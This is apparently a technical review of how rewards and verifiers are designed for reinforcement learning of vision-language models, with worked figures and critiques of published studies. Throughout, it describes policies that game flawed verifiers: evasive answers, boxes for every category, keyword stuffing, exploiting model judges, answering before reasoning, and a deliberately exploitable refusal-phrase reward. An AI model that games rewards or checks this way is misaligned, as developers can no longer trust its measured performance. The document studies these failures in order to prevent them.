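Rules that accept answers within a set distance of the target need a sensible limit. In the screen-control task of *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026), a click earns the extra reward if it lands within 0.14 of the screen's diagonal from the target. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, that is about 368 pixels, or a third of the screen's width, so a click on the neighbouring button could easily qualify.

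For text recognition, the GLM verifier counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the answer into the reference. It then computes

$$
R = 1-\frac{d_{\text{edit}}(\text{answer},\text{reference})}{\max(|\text{answer}|,|\text{reference}|)},
$$

where the bars denote length in characters. If a receipt shows "43.0" and the policy writes "43", two characters are missing out of four and the reward is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Training for speech recognition uses a similar measure that counts words instead of characters.

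Edit distance weights all characters equally. If the page reads "Invoice 4307" and the policy writes "Invoice 4301", one of twelve characters is wrong and the reward is 0.92, although the transcription is useless for finding the invoice. The skill-decoupled method instead measures token overlap, which ignores word order. If each word is one token, half the tokens match and the reward falls to 0.5. *LightOnOCR* (2026), which describes a 1-billion-parameter model for reading documents, uses pass-or-fail tests on synthetic pages, each aimed at a specific kind of error, so a test for the invoice number would give this answer a reward of zero.

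### A collapse across domains

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports that the policy exploited poor verifiers in a mixed training run. The developers had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics, but not the verifiers for two leftover categories, general questions about a single image and general questions about several images. On single-image questions, the policy adjusted its outputs in ways that raised the reward without improving accuracy. On multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly got past the verifier.

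After about step 150, the science reward stopped growing, although its verifier was sound. The overall multimodal score declined, and three science-related benchmarks dropped sharply: MMMU (university-level exam questions), MathVista and AI2D (science diagrams). The developers blame the flawed multi-image reward in particular, and conclude that a weak verifier in any domain can make the whole run collapse.

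In their pilot experiments, the policy gave evasive answers such as "a correct number between 0 and 10" and, to a relativity question, "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Neither answer contradicts the reference, so a judge that looks for agreement may accept both. For counting, a stricter rule removes the problem. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) requires the exact number, and *Youtu-VL* does the same for small counts but gives partial credit for near misses on large ones.

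Problems in one domain could plausibly spread to another because every domain updates the same parameters. The run shows that a well-checked domain can deteriorate while others are earning false reward, but not how often this happens or whether the weak verifiers caused it. The developers show no matching run with only those verifiers repaired, and two were weak at once, so the curves can't separate their effects. An unsuitable data mixture or too many training steps could also stall one domain and lower its benchmark scores. The developers' claim that any weak verifier can make a run fail goes well beyond this evidence, though repairing a verifier takes little effort compared with losing a large run.

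### When random rewards help

Experiments on text-only models seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
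|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Most of these gains did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models generally stayed level or got worse when the reward was random or wrong. Shao and colleagues trace part of the Qwen result to the model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, against 28.0% of the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, even with useless rewards.

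It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a useful habit. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify behaviour that is already frequent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, gives two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The other is that stronger models benefit regardless of model family, because the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy.

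Memorisation probably explains a good part of the gain. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the substitute rewards changed the 7B model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and the outcome depended strongly on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

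There is less evidence for vision-language models. Singh, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *TTRV*, tested random rewards on InternVL2.5-4B as a check on their method, which rewards answers the model gives often. Random rewards lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 52.4% on SEED, a set of questions about everyday images, and from 79.5% to 78.0% on ImageNet-R, which tests object recognition in drawings and other renditions. Their reward raised the two scores by 3.8 and 8.7 points. The test covered only one model and two benchmarks, so it can't show whether the result is due to the image or the model family. A random-reward run on Qwen2.5-VL would help separate these explanations, and would also be a useful control for the many multimodal studies that train only Qwen models.

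The results for text models don't show that a faulty judge is safe. If rewards are assigned by coin toss, a correct count and an evasive answer get the same reward on average, so neither has a lasting advantage. If the judge always accepts the evasive answer, that answer gets a reward of 1 every time, while a policy that tries to count and is right 40% of the time averages 0.4. GRPO will then favour evasion as soon as some rollouts try it. Consistent errors are not always harmful, since rewarding wrong answers also helped Qwen2.5-Math. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the outcome depends on the pattern of the verifier's errors, on whether the policy ever writes an answer that exploits them, and on how long and under what constraints training runs.

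### Rewards for listing everything

A verifier without random errors can still reward the wrong behaviour. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw a labelled box around every object of the requested kinds. They first rewarded it with mean average precision (mAP), the standard benchmark score for this task, which accounts for missed objects and false boxes and averages over categories.

The standard scoring program ignores any category that doesn't appear in the image. In training, each prompt named the categories that were present and one to three that were not. A box for an absent category therefore didn't lower the score, and the policy learned to report every category in the prompt. Its answers grew much longer, especially in runs without a KL penalty. When Shen and colleagues tested the model on COCO photographs with all 80 categories in the prompt, so that false boxes counted,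 it did worse than before training.

| Reward during training | mAP on COCO photographs | Score on OVDEval, a harder detection test |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| mAP with a penalty for extra boxes | 21.1 | 31.0 |

The penalty multiplies mAP by the ratio of reference boxes to predicted boxes, capped at 1. For a photograph with three chairs, an answer with nine boxes keeps a third of its score. With this change, the policy began to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes. The same reward improved COCO test scores from 14.4 to 21.9 for the 7B model and from 18.6 to 23.0 for the 32B model. Precision usually rose more than recall, and Shen and colleagues note that the penalty can make a model too cautious about reporting objects.

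Later systems close the loophole in other ways. *Youtu-VL* counts a box for an absent category as a false detection. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* pairs each predicted box with at most one reference box, so the model can't earn the same reward twice by duplicating a box.

A rule can also give too much credit. *Visual-RFT++* (2026) averages the IoU over the boxes the policy predicts, and adds rewards for confidence and format. The average alone would give full marks to a policy that drew a perfect box around one of three chairs and missed the other two.

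### Rewarding the layout

Many recipes add a format reward, usually for putting the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags. This helps the verifier find the answer, but it also gives the policy a second way to earn reward.

Jungo and Fischer (2025), in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to sort scanned documents into 16 classes, such as letters, invoices and budgets. The reward gave 1.0 for the correct class, 0.5 for each of the two tags (reasoning and answer) and 0.5 for putting the reasoning before the answer. It subtracted 0.5 for each surplus tag. But the model began to give its answer first, so the reasoning that followed could not improve it. The model kept doing this after the team enforced the order with a strict format reward. Sometimes it reasoned outside the tags,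 then copied the same reasoning into them after the answer.

The sizes of the rewards may explain why the model answers before reasoning. A correct answer followed by its reasoning earns 2.0, while a wrong answer in the proper order earns 1.5, so the policy loses little by answering first if it is usually right. And if every rollout in a group answers first, none receives the bonus for order, so the group gives the policy no incentive to change the order. The model reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for supervised training on the same documents. On a version with only ten classes, the problem did not appear and reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than supervised training, 90.2% to 89.3%. Jungo and Fischer think answering first may account for the lower score, but they did not test this separately.

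An alternative is to make correct formatting a condition for any reward instead of giving a bonus for it. For symbolic reasoning, the skill-decoupled method gives a malformed response no reward, whatever its answer, so a neat layout can't compensate for a mistake. But a policy that rarely produces the required format will rarely receive any reward, which is one reason to teach the format before reinforcement learning begins.

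Format checks can also discourage bad style. The GLM system gives a low reward to responses with long repetitive passages or extensive mixing of Chinese and English. It also penalises final-answer markers in replies to open-ended questions, which have no single answer to mark.

### Verifier designs in 2026

The basic rules have changed little since the GLM report of July 2025. Systems reported in 2026 still use box overlap for locating objects, text comparison for transcription and a judge for answers that rules can't settle. The way developers organise and monitor the verifiers has changed more.

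*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), from the same developers, describes joint training on more than 30 task categories. A separate reward system now runs the rule-based checks locally, sends other answers to judge models and combines the scores. Each training example is labelled by source, so the developers can track reward and success rates for each source. With such records, they would have quickly noticed the stalled science reward in the earlier collapse. The records alone would not have revealed the multi-image shortcuts, because reward also rises when a policy learns to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

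The new report, *GLM-5V-Turbo*, also gives a more favourable account of mixing domains. It reports that reinforcement learning causes less interference between domains than supervised training does, and that narrow tasks which oscillate when trained alone can become steadier in a mixture. Abilities left out of the mixture sometimes decline. These observations are compatible with the earlier collapse, since shared parameters can spread both good and bad behaviour across domains, but *GLM-5V-Turbo* does not report a controlled test of verifier quality either.

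After a general stage of reinforcement learning, Keye-VL-2.0 trains separate expert models for locating objects, spatial understanding, mathematics, counting and text recognition. Each expert has its own data and reward, so a weak verifier for one skill can't disturb the training of the others during this stage. Spatial answers are still hard to check because many spatial questions have no simple rule for correctness.

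Judges have also become large models. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about twelve times as many parameters as the policy, to check answers to general visual questions. For open-ended tasks without a reference, it uses learned preference models and adds penalties from other models to limit reward hacking. A larger judge may be harder to fool, but if it receives only the final answer, it can't distinguish a guess from an answer based on the right part of the image.

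## Rewarding the use of evidence and measuring how rewards are exploited

A model can reach a correct final answer using invented visual evidence. In the café example, one rollout miscounted the chairs and still answered 3. Rewarding final answers therefore trains perception only indirectly.

In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) classified a model's mistakes on WeMath, a visual mathematics benchmark, before and after GRPO training. Reasoning errors fell substantially, but perception errors barely changed. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that after Qwen3-VL-4B was trained on final answers, its attention still did not match the annotated image regions that supported the answer. The mismatch was larger in hallucinated responses.

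Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, looked for the cause with two synthetic puzzles, Sudoku and graph colouring. The model first copies the puzzle from the image into text and then solves it, so a program can check the two steps separately. A perfect copy gets no reward if the reasoning then fails. In two models of about 2 billion parameters, the reward's correlation with correct reasoning was 0.65 to 1.00, but its correlation with a correct copy was only 0.34 to 0.43.

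An obvious remedy is to reward the evidence as well, but the policy then optimises against whatever checks the evidence.

### Three rewards for the same questions

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens as a reward takes more information into account. They trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on safety questions, which pair an image with a request. The model should answer benign requests and refuse risky ones. Each model first had supervised training on 2,439 examples, then GRPO on 649 questions with eight rollouts per group. The test set had 320 questions, 239 of them benign. The team compared three rewards:

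- The outcome reward depends on whether the response contains a refusal phrase. A risky request earns +3 for refusing and −3 for answering, and a benign one earns +1.5 for answering and −1.5 for refusing.
- The answer reward gives a similar score half weight and adds $3\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the share of a reference answer's words that appear in the response. Matching a quarter of the words adds 1.5 points.
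- The evidence reward also adds points for naming things on a prepared list of what the image shows. It subtracts points for content words found neither on that list nor in the reference.

All three also subtract 0.01 per word, penalise heavy repetition, and add 0.1 to any response of more than five words.

Yao and colleagues expect the outcome reward to cause needless refusals, because twice as much reward is at stake on risky requests. However, GRPO removes much of that difference by dividing by each group's standard deviation. The formula also suggests that a model could raise its reward by giving short, vague replies. Once all eight rollouts answer a benign request, they get the same score for answering, and only length and repetition separate their rewards. A vague six-word reply scores 1.54 and a helpful sixty-word reply scores 1.00, so GRPO will reinforce the vague one.

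### Four measures of exploitation

To judge true quality, Yao and colleagues used an oracle, Qwen3-VL-235B, which received the image, the request, its risk label and a reference answer. The oracle labelled each response as hacking or not, counting needless refusals, stock phrases and generic answers as hacking. In a separate comparison, it scored the responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10. Four measures follow from these judgements:

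- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the oracle labels as hacking.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in score, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_{\text{after},i}-s_{\text{before},i})$, over $N$ questions. A negative gap means that responses got worse on average.
- The worse rate is the share of questions on which the score fell.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the hacking rate among only those questions where the new response earns more training reward than the old one.

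Suppose that four of ten new responses are hacking, and that five of the ten, including three of the hacking ones, earn more reward than before. The hacking rate is 4/10, or 40%, and the newly rewarded failure rate is 3/5, or 60%, so the increases in reward have gone disproportionately to hacking responses.

| Model size | Hacking, outcome reward | Hacking, answer reward | Hacking, evidence reward | Worse rate, answer reward | Gap, answer reward |
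|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

Under the outcome reward, the gap was −0.98 at 2B and still −0.64 at 32B. At 32B, 54.9% of responses were worse than before reinforcement learning, three times the share labelled as hacking. A reply that becomes slightly less helpful scores lower without counting as hacking. With the answer reward, the average improved at every size, yet more than a quarter of the 32B model's responses got worse.

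Under every reward, larger models had lower hacking rates, but some of this difference may reflect ability. A stronger model gives fewer generic answers with or without reinforcement learning, and Yao and colleagues don't report hacking rates for the supervised models. The gap and the worse rate are more informative because they compare each model with its own starting point. The answer reward also has a built-in advantage, since both it and the oracle compare responses with a reference answer.

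The newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the hacking rate at 2B and 32B under both the outcome and the answer reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "actively creates new failures", but their measure doesn't establish this because it doesn't require the old response to have been sound. If training shortens a needless refusal, the reward rises and the response counts as a newly rewarded failure, even though the model was already failing. Counting the cases where the oracle accepted the old response and rejected the new one would test the claim directly. The worse rate is better evidence that training did harm.

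When the team added questions of unclear risk to both training and test, hacking by the 2B model rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer reward. The outcome reward gives 2.0 for refusing these questions and 0.5 for answering them, even though the reference responses answer them and add a short safety note. Hacking rose by nearly as much under the answer reward, which favours answering, so the outcome reward's incentive to refuse can't fully explain the increase.

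Yao and colleagues also trained models on questions about charts. When they rewarded format alone, the training reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

### Keyword lists and model judges

The evidence reward drew on more information than the answer reward, yet it produced more hacking at all four sizes. Its formula may explain why. If the prepared list for an image has 16 words, a response that mentions four of them gains 0.38 points and one that mentions nine gains 0.56, whether or not it says anything true about them. Accurate remarks count as hallucination if they use words that are on neither list, and a response loses 0.8 points if half of its content words are unlisted. A string of listed nouns can therefore score higher than a correct explanation in the model's own words.

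Hacking at 2B rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, which is seven more responses out of 320 and could be chance. Hacking also rose at the other three sizes, which makes chance less likely, although all four models answered the same questions. With the unclear questions included, hacking at 2B rose from 30.6% to 36.7%, or about 31 more responses out of 512. Together, these results suggest a real but modest effect.

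For charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword lists with a model judge that received the image and the response. They added 1 point to the reward if the judge rated the response grounded, 0.25 if partly grounded, and −1 if not grounded. They instructed the judge not to accept a refusal that merely listed visible objects. Hacking fell from 10.0% under the answer reward to 8.5%. They infer that evidence rewards help when the verifier is reliable and do harm when it isn't.

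The experiment alone can't support that inference, because the verifier and the task changed together. Nobody tested the keyword lists on charts or the judge on safety questions. The rewards also have different terms, since the judge's single verdict replaced both the bonus for naming objects and the penalty for unlisted words.

Another problem is that Qwen3-VL-235B, the judge in chart training, apparently also scored the chart results, since it is the only oracle the study describes. An appendix states that the oracle is never called during training, which is true of the safety experiments but not of this one. A policy that had learned to satisfy this model, including its mistakes, could get a lower hacking rate without reading charts any better.

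The published instructions for detecting hacking are also a poor fit for charts, because they cover needless refusals and safe-looking output but not misread bars or invented figures. Yao and colleagues give neither a chart version nor the number of chart questions, so readers can't tell whether a fall of 1.5 points exceeds chance. Testing both verifiers on both tasks, with people or an unrelated model as the oracle, would settle the matter.

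### A reward for one fixed phrase

Yao and colleagues also compared three training algorithms under a reward designed to be exploited. A response earned 5 points if it used the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", whatever the question. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else earned −1. Responses longer than 15 words lost points. The team trained 2B, 4B and 8B models for two passes over 500 questions and tested them on 500 more.

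The algorithms were GRPO, DAPO and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group.

| Algorithm | Hacking at 2B | Hacking at 8B | Range across the three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | about 50% | about 50% | 48–53% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% | 45.5–67.2% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |

Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable and advise against RLOO. But under this reward, the best policy for all three algorithms is to give every question the same refusal, so the test measures how far each one moved towards that policy in two passes. RLOO reached a high reward fastest at 2B and GRPO slowest, but the same speed would be an advantage with a sound reward.

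RLOO may even have produced a policy that refuses every request. Correctly refusing a risky request doesn't count as hacking, so such a policy would still have a hacking rate below 100%. The nearly constant 67–68% could be that maximum.

The size of the reward matters too. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight uses the fixed sentence and earns 5, while the other seven earn −1. GRPO gives the successful rollout an advantage of 2.65. RLOO, which usually doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives it 6. If success earned 1 and failure 0, as in many ordinary runs, GRPO's advantage would still be 2.65 but RLOO's would be only 1. Optimisers that rescale their updates cancel part of this difference, but the ranking could easily change with 0/1 rewards.

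Why DAPO improved with size is also uncertain. Yao and colleagues credit its separate upper and lower clipping limits, but their settings list a single limit of 0.2. The experiment is a useful warning that an algorithm that learns faster also exploits a bad reward faster, but it is weak grounds for choosing an algorithm when the reward is mostly right.

### Checklists of simple visual questions

A verifier is harder to satisfy with stray keywords if it asks specific questions with short answers. PEARL, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, attaches such a checklist to every training problem. For a geometry problem, one item might ask what length is marked on side AB, with the answer 10. Training then proceeds as follows:

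1. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes the checklist from the problem and its answer.
2. The policy answers the whole checklist five times without writing out any reasoning. A rule marks each item, and the reward for an attempt is the share of items it got right.
3. If every item is wrong in all five attempts, the policy skips the main problem at this step.
4. Otherwise the policy writes five solutions to the main problem, and a rule rewards them in the usual way.
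5. The optimiser multiplies the advantages of these solutions by the average checklist score, or by 0.5 if the score is higher. It also trains on the checklist answers themselves, with a weight of 0.1.

The gate in step 3 is lenient. With four items and five attempts, one correct answer out of twenty opens it, although the multiplier in step 5 is then only 0.05. The multiplier is also the same for every solution to a problem. If the checklist score is 0.4, a solution based on a correct reading of the diagram and one that reached the right answer from an invented length both keep 40% of the same positive advantage. PEARL gives less weight to problems whose images the policy reads badly, but it doesn't distinguish solutions that used the evidence from those that didn't.

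| Model | GRPO, average of six benchmarks | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.1 | 63.5 |

Most of the gain seems to come from practising on the checklist. Setting the weight of the checklist answers to zero lowered the 7B average from 47.9 to 44.8, close to plain GRPO. Longer checklists, based on detailed image descriptions, averaged 45.5, which was worse than the short ones.

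Yao and colleagues found exploitable rewards and recommend PEARL's checklists as gates that avoid them. But PEARL rewards checklist answers directly, so any protection comes from items that are hard to answer without reading the image. Zhang and colleagues don't measure a hacking rate.

A later evaluation, *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, questions whether the items meet that standard. It reports that existing checklists contain items that are irrelevant to the problem, answerable from its text, or dependent on extra calculation. PEARL's guidelines allow one-step calculations and items worked out backwards from the answer. The evaluation team had GPT-5.6 Luna write stricter checklists for Geometry3K and trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on them.

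Plain GRPO averaged 35.20% over seven benchmarks. Adding the checklist objective, with both objectives updating the whole model, lowered the average to 34.00%. When the checklist objective updated only the vision encoder and the final-answer objective updated the rest, the average rose to 37.21%.

This reward also accounts for how much evidence a checklist provides. An attempt counts as positive if more than 70% of its checklist items are right, and its weight depends on how strongly the score indicates that the model's true accuracy is above 70%. Two correct answers out of two give a weight of 0.31, and four out of four give 0.66. The improvement in perception itself was small. On validation problems, the model gave 7,084 correct checklist answers, about 2.5% more than a model trained with Perception-Aware Policy Optimization.

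The comparison does not include PEARL because its training code was unavailable. The version that updated the whole model had no gate and used a different reward, so its poor result doesn't refute PEARL. PEARL had improved the same 3B model on Geometry3K from 35.3 to 37.8 over its own six benchmarks. The poor result does show that adding a checklist can make training worse.

### Descriptions that suffice for an answer

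Checklists need someone to write the items in advance. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, instead have the policy describe the image and then test the description:

1. The policy sees the image and the question. It writes a description, its reasoning and an answer.
2. The same model receives the question and the description, without the image, and answers again.
3. If the second answer is correct, the description earns a reward of 1.
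4. The optimiser computes separate advantages for the two passes and adds their losses.

The second pass needs no additional model. Twenty training steps on a 7B model took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 for ordinary GRPO.

This reward tests whether a description is sufficient to answer the question, not whether it is true. For example, "There are three red chairs along the back wall" leads to the right count even if the chairs are by the window. A policy can also put its answer in the description and copy it in the second pass. On a four-option question, an empty description passes a quarter of the time by chance.

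*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B, for the second pass. Its method, MoCA, has the policy alternate between marked blocks of observation and reasoning, and gives the text-only model only the question and the observations. MoCA also penalises observations that exceed a length limit, which discourages the policy from describing everything.

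MoCA also uses the result to adjust the penalty on observation tokens when the final answer is wrong. Suppose a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.6 and the adjustment is set to one half. If the observations were sufficient, the mistake was probably in the reasoning, so the observation tokens get −0.3. If the observations were insufficient, their tokens get −0.9. The reasoning tokens keep −0.6 in both cases.

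Three annotators checked 979 descriptions, and the text-only model agreed with their majority verdict on 86.3%. The model accepted 44 (13%) of the 339 descriptions that the annotators found insufficient. These errors matter most for reward hacking because the policy can exploit them. The annotators worked from the question, the description and the correct answer, apparently without the image, so the agreement rate does not measure whether the descriptions were true.

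The perception reward helped where small visual details matter. On V\*, which tests finding details in large images, a 7B model scored 86.6% with the full method and 79.7% without the perception reward. On MathVista, it scored 73.8% with the full method and 74.4% without the reward. Wang and colleagues also tried a language model as a simple judge of final answers, but the policy learned to exploit it. Making the judge follow a fixed step-by-step procedure raised its accuracy on 273 difficult answer pairs from 79.1% to 91.9%.

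Other teams' results for Vision-SR1 are mixed. In the PEARL comparison, it scored 37.2 to GRPO's 34.8 at 3B, but 42.1 to GRPO's 44.2 at 7B. In *PEAR* (2026), Vision-SR1-7B averaged 46.84 over eight benchmarks, while R1-ShareVL-7B, another model trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 50.70. Such rankings also reflect differences in training data and settings, so they can't isolate the effect of the description reward.

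Wu and colleagues isolated it by training Qwen3-VL-2B on graph colouring with four rewards. They knew each graph's true connections, so they could measure how well each reward tracked correct perception. Every reward except the first in the table weighted perception and the final answer equally.

| Reward | Correlation with correct perception | Perception accuracy after training | Final accuracy |
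|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.35 | 22.6% | 18.8% |
| With self-check, one attempt | 0.32 | 21.8% | 18.4% |
| With a judgement by Gemini 3 Flash | 0.96 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| With the true list of connections | 1.00 | 25.4% | 22.4% |

The self-check, modelled on Vision-SR1, brought no gain. It works badly here because the model often fails to colour a graph even from a perfect description. After ordinary training, the model solved only 31.0% of problems when given the true connections. Allowing four attempts at the self-check raised the correlation to 0.66 but required more computation. On Sudoku, the same change raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.71.

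Here the task stayed the same while the verifier changed, a control that Yao and colleagues' comparison lacked. The result supports their view that reliability matters, though the gain from the Gemini judge is only 2.2 points, or 11 of 500 test problems. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring a reward's correlation with correct perception before using it. That check can rule out a weak verifier with little effort, but a high correlation at the start doesn't guarantee that the verifier will stay reliable once the policy begins to exploit the verifier's errors.

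On ordinary visual questions, Qwen3-VL-30B judged whether a description was both faithful to the image and sufficient to answer the question. With this method, the 2B model scored 28.7% on MathVerse, compared with 27.4% under ordinary reinforcement learning, and 25.1% on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, compared with 24.2%. Its HallusionBench score was 63.6% under both methods.

A faithful description helps only if the model uses it in its reasoning. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) points out that a perception reward does not constrain how the model uses its observations. Perception and reasoning can also compete within a training run. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, giving perception more weight improved copying but weakened reasoning, and for one of the four combinations of model and puzzle, every mixture they tried did worse than rewarding final answers alone. *From Seeing to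 Thinking* (2026) instead trains the two abilities in separate stages, which beat merged training by 0.95 to 3.77 points across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

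## Sampling answers so that each group teaches something

The policy learns nothing from a group in which every rollout receives the same reward, even a reliable one, because all the advantages are then zero. Such a group takes as long to generate as a useful one, and *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports that generating rollouts takes up most of the training time.

### The chance of a mixed group

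Suppose the verifier returns 1 or 0 and the policy answers a particular question correctly with probability $p$. It samples its $G$ rollouts independently, so all of them are correct with probability $p^G$ and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. In every other case the group contains both right and wrong answers, which gives

$$
P_{\text{mixed}} = 1-p^G-(1-p)^G .
$$

$P_{\text{mixed}}$ is $1-2/256=0.99$ with eight rollouts and $p=0.5$. It drops to 0.57 at $p=0.9$, because the chance that all eight are correct rises to 0.43.

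| Success rate on the question | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Larger groups are more likely to contain both correct and incorrect answers, but the same number of rollouts then covers fewer questions. At a success rate of 90%, 1,600 rollouts yield about 114 mixed groups of 8 or 81 mixed groups of 16.

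Average accuracy on a training set is a poor predictor of how many groups will be mixed. If the policy solves half the questions 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, its average accuracy is 50%, but only 15% of its groups of eight are mixed.

### Groups that are mixed by luck

A mixed group can still be useless. If a policy guesses at random among four options, $p$ is 0.25 and $P_{\text{mixed}}$ for eight rollouts is 0.90. Most groups then produce non-zero advantages, even though only luck separates the right answers from the wrong ones. GRPO reinforces the whole text of each rollout that guessed correctly, including any made-up description of the image.

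Guessing also affects questions that the policy can partly answer. Suppose it reads the image correctly in 40% of its rollouts and guesses at random among four options in the rest. Its success rate is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. Lucky guesses make up 0.15/0.55, or about 27%, of its correct answers.

This is why the GLM developers turn multiple-choice questions into fill-in questions when the answer is unique. "Is side AB 6, 8, 10 or 12 units long?" becomes "How long is side AB?" If a blind guess now succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of a mixed group falls from 0.90 to 0.08. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) did the same with all their training questions in *NoisyRollout*. The conversion fails for questions such as "Which of these statements is true?", which have no answer without their options, and it doesn't help much when the answer is a small count, which is easy to guess in any format.

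Length limits can also create misleading differences in reward. A rollout that hits the limit while still reasoning gives no answer and normally earns zero, even if its reasoning was sound. The GLM developers cut off the reasoning at that point and make the policy answer immediately, so the reward depends on what it has worked out by then.

### How useful groups run out

As training proceeds, the policy answers more questions either always correctly or always wrongly. In *VL-Rethinker* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the share of examples with non-zero advantages fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 updates of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. *Skywork R1V2* (Chris, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall from about 60% to under 40% in a 38-billion-parameter model. After 200 steps of a GLM pilot run, the policy answered more than half of all questions with over 90% accuracy.

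Wang and colleagues, citing the work on DAPO, point out that text-only training shows the same trend. The shortage of useful groups therefore can't by itself explain why training with images would be less stable. Images do add one cause of uniform failure. A policy that misreads the same label in every rollout will get every answer wrong, however well it reasons.

The useful share declines partly because the model improves, but the decline makes updates noisier. In a batch of 512 rollouts, about 205 carry a signal when the useful share is 40%, and about 102 when it is 20%. Averaging over half as many rollouts increases the noise relative to the signal by a factor of about 1.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the instability of their plain GRPO runs to this drop in useful rollouts.

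### Replaying useful answers

Wang and colleagues fill the gaps with answers from earlier batches, a method they call Selective Sample Replay:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each question, and the program computes their advantages.
2. The program drops every answer whose advantage is zero and stores the others in a buffer.
3. It refills the batch to its original size from the buffer, drawing answer $j$ with probability $|\hat A_j|^\alpha/\sum_k|\hat A_k|^\alpha$.
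4. After every 1,024 questions, it empties the buffer and starts sampling from the updated policy.

If only 20% of a 512-answer batch is useful, the update uses about 102 new answers and 410 repeated ones. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the draw favours large advantages. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, so with $\alpha=1$ the program picks the correct answer seven times as often as each wrong one.

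Emptying the buffer whenever the sampling policy changes keeps the data fairly fresh, because stored and new answers come from the same version of the policy. Bias is a larger problem, because replay favours surprising successes and failures, which are also where lucky guesses and verifier errors are likely to be. A wrong reward can then influence several updates instead of one.

Wang and colleagues tested the steps separately on a 7B model:

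| Training method | MathVision | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.0 | 70.9 | 51.4 | 38.8 | 26.2 |
| GRPO, dropping zero advantages | 28.5 | 72.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 26.9 |
| GRPO with replay | 29.8 | 72.4 | 53.2 | 40.9 | 29.5 |

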